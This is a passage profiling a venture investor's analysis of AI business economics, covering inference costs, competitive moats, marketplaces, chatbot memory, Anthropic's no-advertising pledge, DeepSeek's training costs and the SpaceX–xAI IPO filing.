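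His firm, Wing VC, has become more cautious and now expects the margins of AI applications to shrink because inference costs grow with use. In its August 2026 article, it argues that applications would still gain the most from another tenfold fall in inference prices, provided that longer tasks don't use up the savings. It favours companies that charge by result, such as Intercom, which charges $0.99 for each problem its customer-service agent solves and can keep the savings when inference gets cheaper.

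## How he analyses AI companies

A company that saves money on inference can keep the savings only if competitors don't force it to cut its prices. Investors call a lasting protection against competitors a moat. Jaipuria's longest piece of company analysis is about which moats will survive AI.

He wrote *Moats in the Age of AI* during what he calls the "SaaSpocalypse", the slump in software shares in early 2026. Some investors feared that AI would make any software product easy to copy. A few predicted that AI would let shoppers bypass Visa, or reduce the food-delivery marketplace DoorDash to one of many interchangeable suppliers. Jaipuria thought they went too far. He considered how AI would affect each of the seven kinds of advantage in Hamilton Helmer's business book *7 Powers*.

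| Advantage | Some of his examples | What he expects |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Salesforce, Amazon Web Services | Weaker for applications, still strong for data centres and model developers |
| Networks | WhatsApp, DoorDash | Dense, trusted networks last |
| Counter-positioning | Netflix against DVD rental | Useful to start-ups early on |
| Switching costs | Salesforce, Workday | Much weaker |
| Brand | Nike, Microsoft | Weaker as a guide to quality, possibly stronger as a sign of reliability |
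| Cornered resource | Moody's, CoStar | Stronger if the resource is truly exclusive |
| Process | Toyota, TSMC | Weaker for ordinary digital work |

He doesn't state a general rule, but most of his answers depend on how much the human work needed to copy a product protects the company that makes it. AI agents reduce that protection if rivals stay away because copying the product would take hundreds of engineers, but the company remains protected if it has something rivals lack and can't quickly produce with more work.

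Switching costs are the clearest case. A company that wants to leave Salesforce has to move years of sales records, rebuild the connections to its other software and retrain its staff. Jaipuria expects agents to do much of this and to run the old and new systems side by side until the new one works, which might cut months of consultants' time to weeks. He accepts that some risk would remain, which seems right, since a failed payroll migration leaves employees unpaid even if the migration cost little.

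Some invented numbers illustrate his argument about scale. Suppose a software product costs $100 million to develop. A company with 10,000 customers spends $10,000 per customer on development, while a rival with 500 customers spends $200,000. If agents cut the development cost to $5 million, the figures fall to $500 and $10,000. The larger company still has a 20-fold advantage, but the rival now has to make up $9,500 per customer instead of $190,000. Data centres don't get cheaper this way, so he thinks scale will continue to protect cloud companies and model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

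Counter-positioning means selling in a way that an established company can't copy without hurting itself. For example, a software company that charges per user loses revenue if AI lets its customers employ fewer people, while a start-up that charges per completed task doesn't have this problem. But Jaipuria warns that established companies now know this danger well, and that the AI labs have no old business to protect either.

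He also distinguishes exclusive data from data that was merely tedious to collect. CoStar has spent years gathering details of commercial property deals that brokers can't easily get elsewhere. A company that only organised public web pages is more vulnerable, because language models can now do the same job cheaply.

He advises founders to look for exclusive data, real network effects and processes that improve with use, and to build a trusted brand over time. He suggests that being "extremely AI-native" is a good first process. That suggestion is the weakest part of the essay, because he has just argued that agents bring good digital practices to everyone. Adopting agents early may help a company for a year or two, but its rivals can buy the same ones.

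He is more candid about switching costs. He tells founders that easy migration will help them take customers from older companies but then make those customers harder to keep. Kay.ai, one of Wing's own investments, works with insurance brokers' existing systems, so brokers can adopt it easily and, by his reasoning, could also drop it easily.

Jaipuria had already written about this subject in an essay for Wing, *Leveraging Large Language Models to build a defensible startup*, probably from 2023. In it he discussed the complaint that many AI start-ups were just "wrappers on OpenAI", meaning thin products built on somebody else's model. He was writing for founders about how to design a product, and by 2026 he was applying the same question to large listed companies.

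### Are marketplaces safe?

Jaipuria argues that marketplaces like DoorDash are safer than most software companies because their density and trust are "structural, not labor-based." An AI voice agent could phone a restaurant that has never joined a delivery service and place an order, so a new marketplace could offer more restaurants than it has signed up. A shopper's agent could also compare several marketplaces and choose the cheapest. But neither agent can put a courier near the restaurant at dinnertime or produce years of customer reviews.

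The best objection comes from Toby Rogers, who writes the newsletter *The Punk PM*. He points out that a chatbot such as ChatGPT can find out what somebody wants before they open a marketplace's app. As a result, the marketplace loses its direct relationship with the customer, then the data, and eventually the power to set prices.

This could happen even if Jaipuria is right about couriers. DoorDash might deliver as many meals as before but earn less on each, because the chatbot could send the order to a competitor unless DoorDash offered better terms. He mentions agents that shop around, but thinks they threaten only "shallow exclusivity".

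Density protects a marketplace from being replaced, but it doesn't guarantee the marketplace's current profits, which depend largely on how many good alternatives there are. If one service has nearly all the couriers in a town, the chatbot's maker needs that service and can't bargain very hard. If two or three services are about equally fast, Rogers has the stronger case.

Other writers disagree with Jaipuria about software and models. Tomasz Tunguz, a venture investor, argues in *What If There Is No Moat Yet?* (2026) that a technical advantage in an application, including a dataset, disappears within a year. He thinks application companies earn their moats later, through scale and brand. The two are partly talking about different things, since the datasets Jaipuria has in mind took years to build and a new start-up wouldn't have one. But they do seem to disagree about scale, which Jaipuria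 expects to matter less for applications and Tunguz thinks will be one of their main protections.

Open models aren't far behind the best ones, and Catalini argues in *Surviving the AI Moatpocalypse* that they have a good chance of taking most of the volume, though not the top of the market. Large developers would then have spent heavily on scale to serve a smaller group of customers who need the best models. So far, companies have moved quickly to the newest models, which supports Jaipuria's view, but that could change if older models become good enough for most work.

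### Chatbot memory

In March 2026, Jaipuria made a similar point about the memory features in chatbots, arguing that memory is a weak moat if users can export it. Memory seems to give users a reason to stay because a chatbot that remembers their job, family and preferred writing style gives better answers than one that knows nothing about them.

This follows from his view of switching costs, and the case is stronger for chatbots than for business software such as payroll, which is harder to move. Much of a chatbot's memory is a few pages of text that a user can copy into a rival product in minutes. The rival can use it immediately because language models read text.

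People stay with a chatbot partly because of their habits, connected accounts and projects they share with colleagues. Exported memory doesn't include these, and they may be harder to move than a list of facts about the user.

### Anthropic's promise about advertising

Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep its chatbot Claude free of advertising. Jaipuria called this a "strategy credit", the technology analyst Ben Thompson's term for a choice that makes a company look principled but requires little sacrifice, usually because its rivals face a harder trade-off. For example, a phone maker that makes its money from hardware can refuse to sell its customers' data without giving up much revenue.

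The description fits Anthropic fairly well, since it earns most of its money from businesses, developers and paying subscribers. OpenAI has far more people using ChatGPT for free, and advertising is an obvious way to pay for them, so the same promise would have cost OpenAI much more.

Anthropic gave different reasons. It said that people tell Claude private things and use it for serious work, where advertisements would be out of place, and that advertising would give it an incentive to steer conversations towards a sale rather than to help. But it also said openly that its business model relied on business contracts and subscriptions.

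These explanations are compatible, since a company can believe in a policy that also costs it little, and users benefit either way. Jaipuria's remark is more useful as a warning against inferring too much from the promise. The promise is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if keeping Claude free of advertising became expensive, for instance if it gained hundreds of millions of free users.

### Working out what AI costs

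Private AI companies publish few financial accounts, so Jaipuria sometimes works from reported figures and estimates. In March 2026 he posted about a Forbes article on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Forbes reported that a customer on the $200 monthly plan could use about $5,000 worth of computing, up from an earlier estimate of $2,000.

The maximum usage available to a customer had therefore risen from 10 to 25 times the subscription price. Most subscribers to any service use much less than the maximum, so it doesn't follow that Anthropic spends $25 for every dollar it collects.

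Suppose one customer in 50 uses the full $5,000 and the other 49 use $100 each. The average is $198, and the plan roughly breaks even. If five customers in 50 use the maximum, the average rises to $590 and Anthropic loses heavily. Without knowing how usage is spread among subscribers, nobody can tell from the Forbes figures whether the plan loses money.

If the $5,000 of computing is valued at Anthropic's list prices, it includes Anthropic's profit. At an inference margin of 70%, an estimate Wing has cited for the company, delivering it would cost $1,500. That is still 7.5 times the subscription price, so the heaviest users would be unprofitable on either measure.

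His January 2025 breakdown of DeepSeek V3 dealt with the opposite problem, a cost that looked too low. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had said training the model cost about $5.5 million, which many people took as the whole cost of building it. DeepSeek had multiplied roughly 2.79 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which gives $5.58 million. The company said this left out earlier research and experiments.

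Jaipuria added the costs of experiments, staff and distillation to the cost of the training run. DeepSeek's figure left out experiments and staff, which clearly belong in the total because developers test many designs on smaller models before they commit to a final run, and they have to pay the people who do it.

To see how much these items could matter, suppose, purely for illustration, that the experiments used three times as much computing as the final run and that 150 researchers cost $200,000 each. The experiments would add about $17 million and the researchers $30 million, bringing the total to about $52 million, more than nine times the published figure.

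Distillation, or training on another model's answers, is harder to count. DeepSeek said it had used its own R1 reasoning model in this way when training V3, so part of R1's cost arguably belongs to V3 as well. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had also trained on the output of OpenAI's models. If so, DeepSeek benefited from work that OpenAI had paid for, but adding that cost to DeepSeek's budget would exaggerate what DeepSeek spent. The cost would be relevant to estimating how much it would take to build such a model without an existing one to learn from.

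DeepSeek later reported that the extra training that turned a V3 base model into R1 cost $294,000. Like the earlier figure, this covers the computing for one stage of training and leaves out most of the work that led up to it. It doesn't settle how much DeepSeek spent in total, but it supports Jaipuria's decision to treat the training run as only one of its costs.

### SpaceX's filing

A company that wants to sell shares to the public has to disclose much more than a private one, and venture investors often publish breakdowns of the filings. Turck and Kabeer (2025), who had earlier covered companies such as Snowflake and Palantir, examined CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI, in *Quick S-1 Teardown*. They found that it had the fast growth and large losses typical of a young technology company, but otherwise looked very unlike most companies that go public.

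SpaceX, the subject of Jaipuria's 2026 issue *Inside the Largest IPO Ever*, is even harder to compare with anything else. (An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public.) It had recently merged with Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which had already merged with the social network X. Including the merged businesses, SpaceX lost $4.9 billion on revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

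Those totals combine three very different businesses. Tunguz separated them in his own breakdown, published the day after the filing. Multiplying his revenue figures by his margins gives each business's approximate operating profit or loss.

| Business, 2025 | Revenue | Operating margin | Operating profit or loss | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink | $11.4 billion | 39% | $4.4 billion | $4.2 billion |
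| Space | $4.1 billion | −16% | −$0.7 billion | $3.8 billion |
| AI, including X | $3.2 billion | −199% | −$6.4 billion | $12.7 billion |

Investors who bought SpaceX shares for the rockets were also buying a very expensive AI business. Starlink, the company's satellite internet service, earned several times what the rockets lost. Together they made an operating profit of nearly $3.8 billion, but the AI business turned that into an overall loss of about $2.6 billion. AI brought in 17% of revenue and took 61% of capital spending, the money spent on long-lasting assets such as data centres and satellites.

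The choice of profit measure also makes a large difference. Tunguz reports that SpaceX had "adjusted EBITDA" of $6.6 billion in the year it lost $4.9 billion. EBITDA leaves out interest, tax and depreciation, which is the yearly charge for equipment wearing out or becoming obsolete. Companies usually adjust it further by leaving out pay in shares. Depreciation is a real cost for an AI business, which has to replace its chips every few years. Ignoring it makes SpaceX's results look especially good, because the company's capital spending was $20.7 billion, more than its revenue.

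SpaceX's losses then grew from 26 cents for every dollar of sales in 2025 to 91 cents in the first quarter of 2026, when it lost $4.27 billion on revenue of $4.69 billion. Axios also found a reason for optimism in a contract under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing. That would be $15 billion over a full year, more than four times the AI business's 2025 revenue. It would also make SpaceX heavily dependent on a single customer, which competes with xAI.

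Shareholders who disliked this strategy would have little power to change it, since Musk held 85.1% of the votes.

### Public opinion, safety and regulation

In spring 2026, Jaipuria devoted an issue of the newsletter, *AI Has a Public Perception Problem*, to AI's poor standing with the public.

He doesn't seem to have taken a public position on AI safety or on how governments should regulate AI. He discusses both subjects in *Moats in the Age of AI*, but only as they affect business. He writes that models' unpredictability, false answers and security problems may lead customers to prefer suppliers they already trust. He also writes that regulation protects companies like Moody's, whose credit ratings are written into financial rules.
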